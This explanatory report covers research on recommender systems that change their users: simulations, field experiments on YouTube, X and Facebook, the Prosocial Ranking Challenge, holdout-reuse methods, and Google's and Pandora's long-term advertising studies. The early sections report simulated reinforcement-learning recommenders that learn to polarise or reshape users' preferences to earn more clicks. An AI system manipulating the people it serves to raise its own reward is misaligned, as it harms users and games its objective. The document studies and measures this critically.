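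There are five users. The "strong left" user clicks on left-wing articles with probability 0.4 and on the others with probability 0.1. The "moderate left" user's probabilities are 0.3 for left-wing, 0.25 for centrist and 0.1 for right-wing articles. Two right-wing users mirror them, and a centrist clicks on centrist articles with probability 0.4 and on the others with probability 0.2.

Kasirzadeh and Evans then added a rule for how users change. Whenever a left-wing user is offered a right-wing article, the user's probability of clicking on left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, with the probability capped at 0.75. The reverse applies to right-wing users offered left-wing articles. The rule simplifies a finding by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues, who reported in 2018 that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

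To see why this rule rewards provocation, suppose the factor is always 1.1. Offering the strong left user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 of a click on average, but adds 0.04 to the chance of a click on every later left-wing article. The switch therefore increases total clicks on average if at least eight more articles will follow. Seven right-wing articles in a row would raise that chance to its maximum, and the whole session would yield about 18 clicks, compared with 12 if every article were left-wing.

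The trained recommender behaved in much this way. For most of the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing users left-wing and centrist articles, which helped to identify the type of user. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing articles, although these got few clicks, and in the second half mainly left-wing ones. With right-wing users it did the reverse. The pattern recurred each time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained the recommender, and it also appeared with partisan users the recommender had not been trained on.

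By their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if it would have learned to make different recommendations had recommendations not affected preferences. The centrist user is close to this comparison case, because the rule does not apply to centrists. The recommender mostly offered that user centrist articles, so the detour through opposing articles seems to be a response to the rule.

Kasirzadeh and Evans found the recommender's polarisation of users especially worrying because a much simpler strategy got about as many clicks. The simple strategy offers ten articles at random and then sticks to the source that did best. It also polarises partisans, by accident, because about a third of those ten articles come from the side they oppose. With a factor of 1.1, those opposing articles would raise the strong left user's 0.4 to about 0.55. The comparison therefore does not show how many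 clicks a recommender could get without polarising anyone.

The choice of algorithm also limits the conclusion. Kasirzadeh and Evans used a basic form of reinforcement learning because, unlike the versions suited to large services, it provably converges on the best strategy. Their experiment shows that polarising users is a very good strategy in their simulation, but not that a commercial system, with millions of items and much noisier data, would find an equivalent strategy.

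### Estimating the change before launch

Before launching a new recommender, an operator would ideally find out how it will change users. Carroll and colleagues propose forecasting this from logs of what earlier recommenders showed users and what those users chose.

The researchers first train a neural network to estimate a user's current preferences from their history. Because preferences can't be observed directly, they assume a formula for how preferences turn into choices, and train the network so that applying the formula to its estimates predicts what people actually picked. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they have it produce a list for a simulated copy of the user, predict the user's choice with the trained network and the formula, add the list and the choice to the history, and repeat. Many such runs indicate where users' preferences are likely to go.

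The next problem is to say which changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues avoid answering this directly. They name some changes that they trust not to be especially harmful, which they call "safe shifts", and measure how far a recommender departs from them:

D = Σ_t E[r_t(u_t) − r_t(u_t^safe)]

Here r_t(u_t) is the engagement the chosen item gets from the user after the recommender has changed them, and r_t(u_t^safe) is the engagement the same item would get from someone with the safe preferences. If the safe preferences are the user's initial ones, D is the part of the score that comes from changed users. In the outrage example, D was 3.9 − 2.4 = 1.5. The second version of "safe" uses the preferences a person would develop if the recommender chose items at random. Carroll and colleagues call these changes natural preference shifts.

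To discourage unsafe changes, they trained a recommender to maximise the sum of three equally weighted scores: engagement judged by users' current, initial and natural preferences. They tested this on simulated users whose tastes are points on a circle. Users begin near 130 degrees and, following a model from economics, tend to adopt tastes that they expect their feed to satisfy. Users near 270 degrees choose more predictably, so a recommender can get more engagement from them.

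| Recommender | Judged by current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with safe-shift scores | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term, with safe-shift scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead scored 7.49 on engagement, 31% more than the myopic recommender's 5.71, but its items would have had no value for users with their original tastes. The myopic recommender pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly. Judged by users' initial preferences, its score falls by 3.72, or about two thirds. In this simulation, making the recommender myopic reduced user shaping but left much of it in place.

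Adding the safe-shift scores to the long-term recommender's target greatly improved its results on those scores, as expected, but Carroll and colleagues also plotted users' preferences over time and found that they stayed closer to where they began. They describe the loss of engagement as slight, though few companies would say that of the 30% drop relative to the unrestricted long-term recommender. Relative to the myopic recommender, the drop was about 8%.

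These results assume that the operator knows exactly how users change. When Carroll and colleagues instead used the learned model to both train and evaluate the recommenders, it still ranked them correctly. Its estimate of the combined score was 15.15 for the recommender with safe-shift scores, close to the true 15.52, but 7.17 for the one without them, whose true score was 3.36. Because the model greatly overestimated the score of the recommender that changed users most, an operator could use it to choose between two designs but should be wary of using it to certify one.

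### How much depends on the assumed users

One objection to these simulations is that researchers wrote the rules for how the users change. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a long-term recommender would gain from manipulating people, and they acknowledge that not every real setting is like this. Sparr, who started from Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, writes that the software tampers with users if the polarising mechanism is present. If opposing articles had no effect on partisans, the recommender would have nothing to exploit. If such articles made partisans milder, the recommender would have reason to avoid them, because they would reduce clicks both now and later.

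Still, the objection does not affect the argument's three premises equally. Two of them do not depend on the simulations: reinforcement learning pursues later rewards, and engagement depends on what users are like. The researchers had to assume the third, that recommendations change people in a direction and to a degree that earns the recommender more reward later than it gives up to change them.

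Recommenders can also do harm in simulations that don't involve polarisation. In Carvalho's *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (2022), simulated people either cooperate with their contacts or cheat them, and they copy contacts who do well. They look for a new contact only when an existing one cheats. Carvalho measures engagement by how often people change contacts, so a recommender gets the most engagement by always introducing cheats. Recommenders trained to maximise engagement generally left the simulated society worse off than those trained to increase cooperation, but not always, which suggests that the training goal alone is not enough to infer harm. The mechanism here is dissatisfaction, so the danger is not specific to one assumption about politics.

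Carroll and colleagues partly answer the objection with an estimator that learns from logs how people change. It also predicted preferences well when they deliberately gave it a somewhat wrong formula for how people choose. But the logs in their test came from simulated users too, and they expect the estimator to need much more data for real people. Measuring how much a recommender changes people requires experiments on people, such as those in which Google measured what users had learned from its advertisements.

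### Experiments with real viewers

The largest direct test of video recommendations found very little change in opinion. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 people in the United States, using a copy of YouTube's interface built for the research. The first experiment was about gun control, and the other three were about the minimum wage.

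In the first three experiments, participants answered a survey, returned a week later to watch up to five videos, and then answered the survey again. After each video, they chose the next from four real YouTube recommendations. For a random half of participants, two of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched and two took the opposite side. For the rest, three took the same side and one took the opposite side. Liberals and conservatives always started with a video from their own side, while moderates started with one from a randomly chosen side.

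The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. The share of liberal videos rose by 6 percentage points among liberals and fell by 12 among conservatives. Most of this could happen without any change in taste, because choosing at random from the slanted lists would shift the share by about 12 points. The recommendations had little effect on opinions, which were measured on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Nearly all the effects were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions were in the third experiment, where conservatives moved 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05.

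The survey could detect small changes in opinion, so insensitivity cannot explain these results. Liu and colleagues calculated that the experiments could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04, and moderates' opinions shifted depending on whether their first video was liberal or conservative, in some cases by two or three times that much. In the fourth experiment, participants could not choose their videos and watched a sequence that either stayed equally extreme or became more so. Which sequence they watched made no substantial difference to their opinions either.

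The results also bear on the rule in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation that opposing content drives partisans further to their own side. If that were true, the balanced recommendations should have polarised people more than the slanted ones, but the conservatives in the third experiment moved slightly in the other direction. The results don't support the rule, though one session is a weak test of it.

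The average participant spent 23 minutes on the site. That is longer than the median exposure of 101 seconds that Liu and colleagues found in comparable persuasion studies, but much shorter than months of daily use. They say they cannot rule out effects of long exposure, or effects on small groups of vulnerable people. They also cite a longer experiment with over 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges towards balanced news changed what people watched but had no detectable effect on attitudes.

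Unlike the simulated recommendations, the slanted ones followed a fixed rule, with no software searching for a sequence that would change a particular viewer. The survey also measured opinions about policy, whereas the simulated recommenders succeeded by changing what people clicked on. Someone can get into the habit of watching angry videos about gun control without changing their opinion on it.

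A feed algorithm changed some political opinions in a seven-week experiment on a real service. In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active X users in the United States to the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological one (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Nearly 5,000 people took part, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more and moved to the right on several current issues. Gauthier and colleagues report that these users became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The switch had no detectable effect on which party they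 identified with.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction. Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the algorithmic feed led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after returning to the chronological feed, so they still saw those activists' posts. Experiments that switch an algorithm off may therefore miss lasting effects it has already had. This may help to explain why, as Bocconi University recounts, an experiment with Meta during the 2020 US election found no measurable effect on political attitudes from turning off Facebook's algorithm.

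This is the best evidence so far that a recommender in ordinary use changes its users for longer than a single session. It does not show that their tastes changed permanently, because people keep following an account until they bother to unfollow it. It also does not show that the change in opinions made people use X more. Use rose at the same time, but that may be simply because the algorithmic feed was more absorbing. The seven-week study supports the premise that recommendations can change people, but leaves open whether any deployed system has learned to change them to increase its own reward.

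### Which preferences should count

Even with perfect data on how users change, an operator could not determine from the data alone which changes to prevent. The simulations use two baselines for evaluating changes, both of which are easy to compute but hard to justify.

Users' initial preferences are the simpler baseline. Carroll and colleagues call this baseline very crude, since a recommender optimized too strongly for it would keep people as they were. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of someone who becomes interested in politics on their own. A system that relied on an old record of that person's interests would keep showing them little about politics, and so serve them badly.

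The other candidate baseline is what people would have come to want with no recommender. Carroll and colleagues would ideally like to know how preferences would develop in someone who could see all the available content and had full control over how their tastes changed. Since no such person exists, they substitute random recommendations. But a random selection still depends on what people happen to upload. If most posts on a service are spiteful, the supposedly natural preferences will be ones formed by seeing mostly spiteful posts. A chronological feed is no better as a baseline, because on X the algorithm had partly shaped which accounts people followed.

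Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, find penalising the wrong kind of change promising, but reject the random baseline. They make a similar criticism of designs that serve the preferences people would have had without the system, which removes the incentive to influence users. In their view, both approaches leave out whether the person welcomes the change. Two people might acquire the same liking for true-crime videos from the same feed, but only one might be glad of it, while the other wishes it would go away. Their clicks could be identical, and analysing what caused the change would not tell the two people apart.

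A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. Someone with a guilty pleasure, for example, may enjoy a film but wish they did not. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them. A recommender that brought about this change would help that researcher, but the initial-preference baseline would penalise the change. People also care how their tastes change, and may resent a taste they acquired because a company found it profitable.

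Ashton and Franklin argue that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. A fast-food restaurant can change what you want for lunch without changing your wish to be healthy. This stability makes meta-preferences a better standard than recent clicks, and an operator can learn about them by asking users. TikTok in effect did this when it asked users whether they spent too much time on the app. Ashton and Franklin suggest going further by asking for consent before showing content that is likely to change someone, much as film classification warns viewers in advance.

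That kind of consent requires a forecast of the change, and Carroll and colleagues' results suggest that such forecasts may be least reliable where they matter most. The initial and random baselines are still useful for flagging large changes, because an operator can estimate them from logs and then ask the affected users whether they welcome the change. But Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender might also change people's meta-preferences. Someone who once wanted to watch less may stop minding after a year of watching, and would then report the change as welcome in a survey. Recording people's wishes before exposure would guard against this, but the operator would then have to decide when to accept that someone has simply changed their mind.

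## The Prosocial Ranking Challenge: testing rankers on outcomes they were not tuned for

A held-out metric is an outcome that is measured but not used to train a recommender or choose between its versions. Meta did nearly the opposite when it judged its interest model largely by the survey question the model had learned to predict.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 9,386 people in the United States saw either their normal feeds or feeds rearranged by one of five experimental rankers. The rankers chose posts using software that estimated how constructive, balanced or newsworthy each post was. The researchers judged the rankers on held-out metrics, which came from surveys and records of use that the rankers never received.

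### Five rankers and their scores

Participants installed a Chrome extension. When they opened Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer, the extension intercepted the first posts the platform sent, usually about 50, and passed them to the researchers' server. The server could reorder, remove or add posts before the page appeared. The server took half a second in every group, including the control group, so that a slower feed could not explain any difference between groups.

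Three of the rankers won a competition judged by academics. The research team chose the other two, *Uprank Bridging* and its variant, which Google's Jigsaw unit partly funded.

- *Uprank Bridging* sorts posts and comments by the average of six scores from Jigsaw's Perspective software, for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* also subtracts points for insults, threats, fearmongering and moral outrage.
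- *Diverse Approval* replaces political posts with ones that a language model expects both average Democrats and average Republicans to find valuable.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaces the most political fifth of the feed with posts that cut across party lines, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat.
- *Add News* inserts posts from 95 reliable news outlets, on topics close to what the user already sees, up to 15% of the feed.

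The second ranker's formula is bridging − ½ persuasion − ½ toxicity, where "persuasion" covers fearmongering, stereotyping and outrage. A post that scores 0.6 on bridging, 0.4 on persuasion and 0.2 on toxicity gets 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.3. A calmer post with scores of 0.5, 0.1 and 0 gets 0.45 and ranks above it, whereas *Uprank Bridging* would have ranked the first post higher.

A feed can do well on such scores without helping anyone. The team had also planned to reward "nuance", but dropped that score after finding that it mostly measured comment length. No one had systematically checked the language model's predictions of what Democrats and Republicans would value.

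Stray and colleagues surveyed participants when they signed up, in the week before the November 2024 presidential election, and in the week before the January 2025 inauguration. The extension also recorded how many minutes they spent on each platform. Before the rankers started, the team registered ten main outcomes and a plan for analysing them, which makes it harder to pick flattering results afterwards. The analysis compares how much each group changed from its starting point.

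### Less polarisation and a slightly worse experience

Affective polarisation is people's dislike of the other party relative to their own. The surveys measured it by asking how warmly participants felt towards each party's voters, on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 degrees, and how comfortable they were having friends from each party. Across the five rankers, an index of these answers fell by 0.027 standard deviations relative to the control group. The thermometer gap between the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of 40. Stray and colleagues compare this with the gap's long-run growth in the United States, about 0.6 degrees a year. The reduction is therefore equal to about two and a half years of growth, or less than 4% of the gap.

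Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index that combines questions about meaningful connections, learning something useful, being affected negatively and seeing content that was bad for the world. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day (roughly 7%) and on Reddit by 0.20 (roughly 11%), while time on X rose by 0.32 (roughly 11%). On their computers, participants spent only about six minutes a day on Facebook, two on Reddit and three on X.

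The experiment found no significant effect on wellbeing, news knowledge, empathy with the other party or support for political violence. The estimated effect on wellbeing was −0.003, with a margin of error of about 0.04. That rules out a large effect, but the experiment could have missed an effect as big as the one it found on polarisation. The estimate for news knowledge is less precise, with a margin of about 0.09.

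### What a single score would have missed

Results differed greatly between the rankers, which the averages don't show. In the table, the first two columns of results are in standard deviations and the last two are in minutes a day. An asterisk marks results statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | Polarisation | Reported experience | Time on Facebook | Time on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
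| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 |

*Add News* reduced polarisation the most, by a narrow margin. But its users reported the largest decline in experience, and it did not improve their knowledge of the news, which it was designed to do. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* reduced polarisation by almost as much with no significant loss of experience, so an operator who measured both polarisation and experience would have good reason to prefer it. An operator who looked only at time on the platform would have favoured that ranker on X but rejected it on Facebook.

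*Add News* may have made the experience worse because political news is often unpleasant to read. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's own summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, mentions this possibility and adds that the team had no real cycle of user testing. A company could probably improve the experience by refining the ranker, but it would first have to know about the problem, which neither the share of news in the feed nor the polarisation index would have revealed.

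The polarisation index combines two changes of similar size. Participants became slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own, although neither change is statistically significant by itself. Up to half of the apparent improvement may therefore come from people liking their own party less. That could be healthy if their loyalty had been uncritical, but many people who hope for less polarisation want warmer feelings towards the other party.

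The researchers were trying to reduce polarisation, which means changing users. They acknowledge that this raises ethical and political questions, and describe their aim as making conflict constructive instead of eliminating it. Ashton and Franklin think a change in someone's preferences should be one the person welcomes, but none of the survey questions asked participants whether they wanted to feel differently about the other party. The recruitment notice told people that the researchers were "trying to make a better user experience", but on average the experience did not improve.

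### How much weight the results can bear

The polarisation result is fragile. Its p-value is about 0.02, which means that if the rankers had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in 50. With ten main outcomes, a strict correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below 0.005. The fall in polarisation would not meet that threshold, though the decline in reported experience would. The 1.5-degree change on the thermometer, on its own, is not significant even at the usual 5% level.

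Many people also dropped out. Of the 17,095 who installed the extension, 9,386 met the conditions for the analysis, which included keeping it for a week, and 3,739 answered the final survey. The rankers cannot have caused the losses in the first week, because everyone kept their normal selection of posts for at least two weeks after joining. These early losses therefore make the sample less typical but do not bias the comparison.

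Dropout could bias the comparison if a ranker annoyed some people so much that they stopped answering surveys. About 53% of participants completed at least one later survey, and the rate was almost the same with and without the experimental rankers. Stray and colleagues also found that characteristics such as education, party and initial polarisation were equally good predictors of who responded in both groups. This check is reassuring but, like the platforms' weighting of survey answers, it cannot account for the effect of mood on who responds.

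The extension worked only on computers. The team recruited people who did at least 30% of their social media use on computers, but participants' phones still showed the platforms' ordinary feeds, which probably diluted the effects. Tracking only computer use also makes the rise in time on X harder to interpret, because someone who moved from reading X on a phone to reading it on a laptop would appear to be using it more.

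The registered plan included combining the five rankers, which made the test more sensitive because all five estimated effects on polarisation were in the same direction. The combined result shows whether changes designed by informed researchers can reduce polarisation, but not which change a platform should make, and the experiment was too small to distinguish the rankers reliably.

The combined figures for time on the platforms are also hard to reconcile with the individual ones. Stray and colleagues report that the five rankers together raised time on X by 0.32 minutes a day, but the simple average of the five is a rise of 0.13 minutes, because *Diverse Approval* cut time there by half a minute. On every platform, the published figures for all five rankers match those for the two *Uprank* rankers alone to within a thousandth of a minute. Stray and colleagues do not explain the match, and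 the rise of 0.32 minutes may describe only those two rankers.

Even as published, the figures fit poorly with the claim of less polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement" in the paper's subtitle. Time on the three platforms together fell by 0.19 minutes a day, just short of statistical significance. The results do support the more modest claim that, on at least some platforms, a ranking can be better for society without reducing the time users spend there.

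### A ten-day experiment on X

An earlier experiment with a more concentrated treatment found a somewhat larger effect. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; a version appeared in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 election campaign. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile.

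The study contained two experiments, each with its own control group. In one, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed, which cut participants' exposure to them by 91%. In the other, it inserted hostile posts that agreed with the participant's politics, which raised exposure by 23%. Researchers measured people's normal responses for the first three days, and the altered feed ran for the next seven.

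Participants shown fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on the day after the experiment than the control group did (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those shown more hostile posts felt 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). Each result only just reaches statistical significance, but the two are more convincing together because opposite changes to the feed had opposite effects.

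Piccardi and colleagues also put short surveys into the feed. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts were less angry and less sad while they read, by about 5 and 4 points on a 100-point scale. By the final survey, the difference in emotions was no longer significant. A team that measured only how people felt while scrolling could not have distinguished this short-lived effect from the one that lasted at least until the next day.

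The Challenge's 1.5 degrees and this shorter experiment's 2.1 degrees measure different things, although Stray and colleagues present them together as evidence that the approach replicates. The 2.1 degrees is the change in warmth towards the other party only. The 1.5 degrees is the change in the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other, which also shrinks when they cool towards their own. If about half of that change came from warmth towards the other party, the comparable figure would be roughly 0.7 degrees, a third of the shorter experiment's result.

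One would expect a smaller effect in the Challenge because its participants had less exposure to the altered feeds. Piccardi and colleagues recruited only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, and told them to use X only through the web. Their participants had X open for an average of 44 minutes a day, compared with about three minutes in the Challenge. But the Challenge's participants had been using their altered feeds for three to four months by the final survey, so novelty is a less likely explanation for the result.

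### How a held-out metric wears out

The Challenge's rankers had fixed formulas, so they could not learn to produce better survey answers. This kept the outcomes independent of the rankers, but it also meant the experiment could not test what happens when a team keeps improving a system. Members of the Challenge team are now building GreenEarth, an open-source recommender for users of Bluesky and related apps. If they chose each new version by its effect on the polarisation index, the index would no longer be held out, even if no ranker ever received it.

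The first problem would be noise, the regressional kind of Goodhart effect. Suppose a team tries 100 changes to a ranker, none of which does anything, and measures the effect of each with random error that has a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest of 100 such results is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above zero, so the best of these useless changes looks like a gain of

2.5 × 0.02 = 0.05

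That is larger than the effect of any ranker in the Challenge, where the standard errors for single rankers were just under 0.02. Luck probably made the Challenge's winner look slightly better than it was too, since the best of five useless rankers would have appeared to reduce polarisation by about 0.02. If a team tested 100 useless changes and launched the one that looked best, and did this ten times in a row, its reported gains would add up to half a standard deviation, but its users would be no better off.

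A repeat test on new participants removes this illusion, because a useless change is unlikely to appear to work by chance a second time. But new participants are expensive. The Challenge's researchers approached more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000 on recruitment. Teams therefore have a strong incentive to reuse the same panel or the same survey answers.

Statisticians can easily correct for the number of tests if a team fixes its 100 ideas in advance, but the usual corrections no longer apply if each idea depends on the earlier results, because the ideas start to reflect chance patterns in that particular sample. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) set out to solve this problem in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*.

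In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) show how quickly this can happen in machine-learning competitions, where contestants submit predictions and see their scores on hidden answers. A contestant who knows nothing about the subject submits many sheets of random yes-or-no guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. The vote adds up each sheet's slight advantage over chance. With 4,000 hidden answers, submitting 1,000 random sheets would yield a combined sheet that scores about 61% on those answers but still about 50% on any others.

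### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Both remedies work by restricting what people learn from the held-out data. Dwork and colleagues' method, Thresholdout, splits the data into a training set, which analysts may study freely, and a holdout set, which they can consult only through a program.

1. The analyst proposes something to measure, such as the average effect of a new ranker on a survey score.
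2. The program calculates it on both sets and compares the two results.
3. If they are close, the program tells the analyst only that the training result holds up.
4. If they are far apart, it gives the analyst the holdout result with some random noise added.

In the paper's introduction, the program returns a noisy training result at the last step. This seems to be a slip, since the analyst already has the training result, and *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes the method as releasing a noisy value from the holdout set.

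Suppose the best of the 100 useless changes shows a gain of 0.05 on the training set and −0.01 on the holdout set, and the program treats results within 0.04 of each other as agreeing. These differ by 0.06, so the analyst receives a noisy number near −0.01 and learns that the gain was not real. If another change shows 0.03 and 0.02, the analyst learns only that the two sets agree. The noise hides the influence of any one person's answers, which makes it hard to tailor the next idea to quirks of the people in the holdout set.

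Most checks therefore use up very little of the holdout's value. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of checks a team can safely run on a holdout grows exponentially with the number of people in it, provided that the team's ideas do not fail too often. A failed check reveals more about the holdout than a passed one, so a team that keeps testing bad ideas will eventually need to replace it.

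The Ladder is simpler. Blum and Hardt designed it for public leaderboards, where a lower error rate is better. The organiser chooses a minimum improvement, or step, and then treats every submission the same way.

1. Calculate the new submission's error rate on the hidden data.
2. If it beats the best published rate by more than the step, round it to the nearest step and publish it as the new best.
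3. Otherwise, publish the old best rate again.

With a step of 0.01 and a best error rate of 0.30, submissions with error rates of 0.295 and 0.40 both get the reply 0.30, while one with 0.274 gets 0.27. The random guesser can no longer tell which submissions did slightly better than average, so they have little to combine. If the number of submissions rises from 100 to 10,000, the amount by which the guesser can distort an ordinary leaderboard grows tenfold, while the Ladder's limit on the error grows by about a quarter.

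The danger is sometimes smaller in practice. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a real contest on judging the quality of photographs, it produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary method, because little overfitting had occurred. They suggest this is because contestants who use the hidden data only to check whether their latest attempt clearly beats their best one are already following the Ladder's rule. A company's launch committee could apply the same rule by telling teams only whether a new ranker clearly beats the current one on the held-out survey.

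That protection often rejects rankers whose real improvements are small. If a ranker truly improves a score by 0.03, the noise is 0.02 and the committee requires a measured gain of 0.04, the ranker will pass only about three times in ten. The committee could safely lower the required gain only by surveying more people. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the data the Ladder needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts, so ten teams sharing one holdout need about ten times as many people as one team.

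### Errors that more data cannot remove

Both methods ensure that a result from the holdout is close to the result for the population it was sampled from. They assume that this population stays the same, which is reasonable for photographs. A recommender can change the people it serves, so last year's survey answers may be out of date. Fresh surveys solve that problem, but separating the effect of a new feed from the effect of changed users still requires briefly showing the new feed to a long-running holdout group.

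Neither method tests whether the question was a good one, either. A yes-or-no question about meaningful connections counts a passing chat and a lifelong friendship equally, however many people answer it. Such flaws matter more under repeated selection, which favours any change that raises the score, including changes that work only through the flaw. For example, the thermometer gap narrows when people think less of their own party. A team that chose versions by that gap for long enough could end up with users who detest both parties equally. The gap would then be zero, and even a new survey of a million people would give the same result.

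## Google's advertising experiments: separating changed users from a changed system

Google's search-advertising team wanted to know whether people who see many poor ads learn to ignore ads in general. The team calls this ads blindness, and uses ads sightedness for the opposite, a growing willingness to click on ads. Both are changes in users, which are hard to measure because people who have spent months with a new version of a service still see a different page from everyone else. A difference in their clicks could therefore come from the page rather than from a change in the users. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how the team dealt with this problem.

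### Putting both groups on the same page

Running an ordinary A/B test for longer does not remove the direct effect of the two versions. That effect is often much larger than the effect of what users have learned, and it shifts with the season and with other updates to the system. Hohnhold and colleagues found it "basically impossible" to remove those shifts by statistical modelling.

They turned instead to the A/A test, in which two groups get identical versions. Engineers normally run A/A tests to look for faults, since a difference between the groups suggests that something is wrong with the experiment. Google's long-term studies have three stages:

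1. In a pre-period, both groups get version A, and the team checks that they behave alike.
2. One group then gets version B, usually for about three months, while the other stays on A.
3. In a post-period, both groups get A again. Any difference between them now comes from what the months on B did to people.

Suppose B shows more adverts than A, and months of B make people 20% less likely to click on any given advert. With invented figures for clicks per 100 searches:

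| | On page A | On page B |
|---|---|---|
| People used to A | 10 | 12 |
| People used to B | 8 | 9.6 |

A long A/B test would end with 10 against 9.6, a loss of only 4%, because the extra adverts on B hide most of the change in users. The post-period compares 10 with 8 and shows the full 20% drop. A test lasting a few days would compare 10 with almost 12, so the company would launch B.

The post-period gives no results until the treatment ends, so the team added a second comparison that runs every day. Each morning, the software draws a new random sample from a large pool of people who normally see A and shows them B for that day only. Analysts compare these newcomers with people who have seen B throughout (12 against 9.6 in the table). Hohnhold and colleagues call this the cookie cookie-day comparison, because Google identified participants by cookies, the small files a website stores in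 a browser.

The two methods agree in the table but may disagree on a feed. In the earlier example of the outrage feed, exposed users in a post-period on the calm feed would rate it 0.75 points lower than the holdout group does. In a daily comparison on the outrage feed, exposed users would rate that feed 1.5 points higher than newcomers do. An operator that ran only the second comparison could announce that its users had become easier to satisfy without noticing that they now enjoyed the calm feed less.

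Because people delete cookies, Google's studies follow those who rarely do, and the measured learning might be peculiar to that group. Hohnhold and colleagues reply that the quality of the adverts predicts the size of the effect, and a cookie problem seems unlikely to vary with advert quality. They also found that larger changes to the adverts produced larger effects.

### What Google found and what it changed

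The team followed ten changes to the number and ranking of adverts. In each case, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. One formula fitted all ten reasonably well, with the same learning rate, λ:

change after t days = final change × (1 − e^(−λt))

If people completed half of the change in 30 days, for example, a two-week test would detect 28% of it and a three-month test 87.5%. A shared rate also lets analysts estimate the final change before it happens.

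Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, trace blindness and sightedness to the quality of the adverts people had already seen or clicked on, including the pages those adverts led to. Google acted on this in 2011 by changing the auction that decides which adverts appear, giving more weight to whether people were satisfied after clicking. It also cut the number of adverts on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business. Although this is the company's own account, it does describe Google showing fewer adverts because of a slow effect that short tests had missed.

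Because three-month studies are slow and expensive, the Google team then built models that predict long-term learning from measures available in short tests, and used them to define what the advertising system should optimise. Google had been monitoring the change in users, and now it made a prediction of that change a target. Users gain as long as Google can raise the score only by showing better adverts. But the score represents people's future willingness to click on adverts, so anything else that increased that willingness would raise it just as much.

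A difference in the post-period does not show harm either. Learning to ignore bad adverts is a lasting change in behaviour, but most people would be glad of it, and Google had more reason to worry about it than its users did.

### Twenty-one months of adverts on Pandora

Some effects take longer than three months to appear. Pandora, an American internet radio service, varied the number of audio adverts for almost 35 million listeners between June 2014 and April 2016. It put 1% of its listeners in each of nine groups and 10% in a control group. Each of the nine groups had a different combination of three, four or six breaks an hour and an average of one, one and a half or two adverts per break. Advertisers did not fill every slot, and the experiment ran only on the mobile app, so the groups heard between 2.7 and 5.0 adverts an hour.

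*Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that by the final month of the experiment, each extra advert per hour reduced listening time by 2.1%. The effect grew over time and settled only after 12 to 15 months. At the start, 1% more adverts reduced listening by about 0.02%. By the end, the same increase reduced it by 0.07%. A test of a month or two could therefore have understated the damage by a factor of three.

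| Source of the lost listening time | Share of the loss |
|---|---|
| Fewer hours on days when people listened | 18% |
| Fewer listening days among active listeners | 42% |
| Fewer people listening at all that month | 40% |

An analyst who measured only how long people listened on the days they used the app would have missed most of the loss. Once people had started the music, they tended to put up with the adverts, perhaps because their commute took the same time either way, but they opened the app less often.

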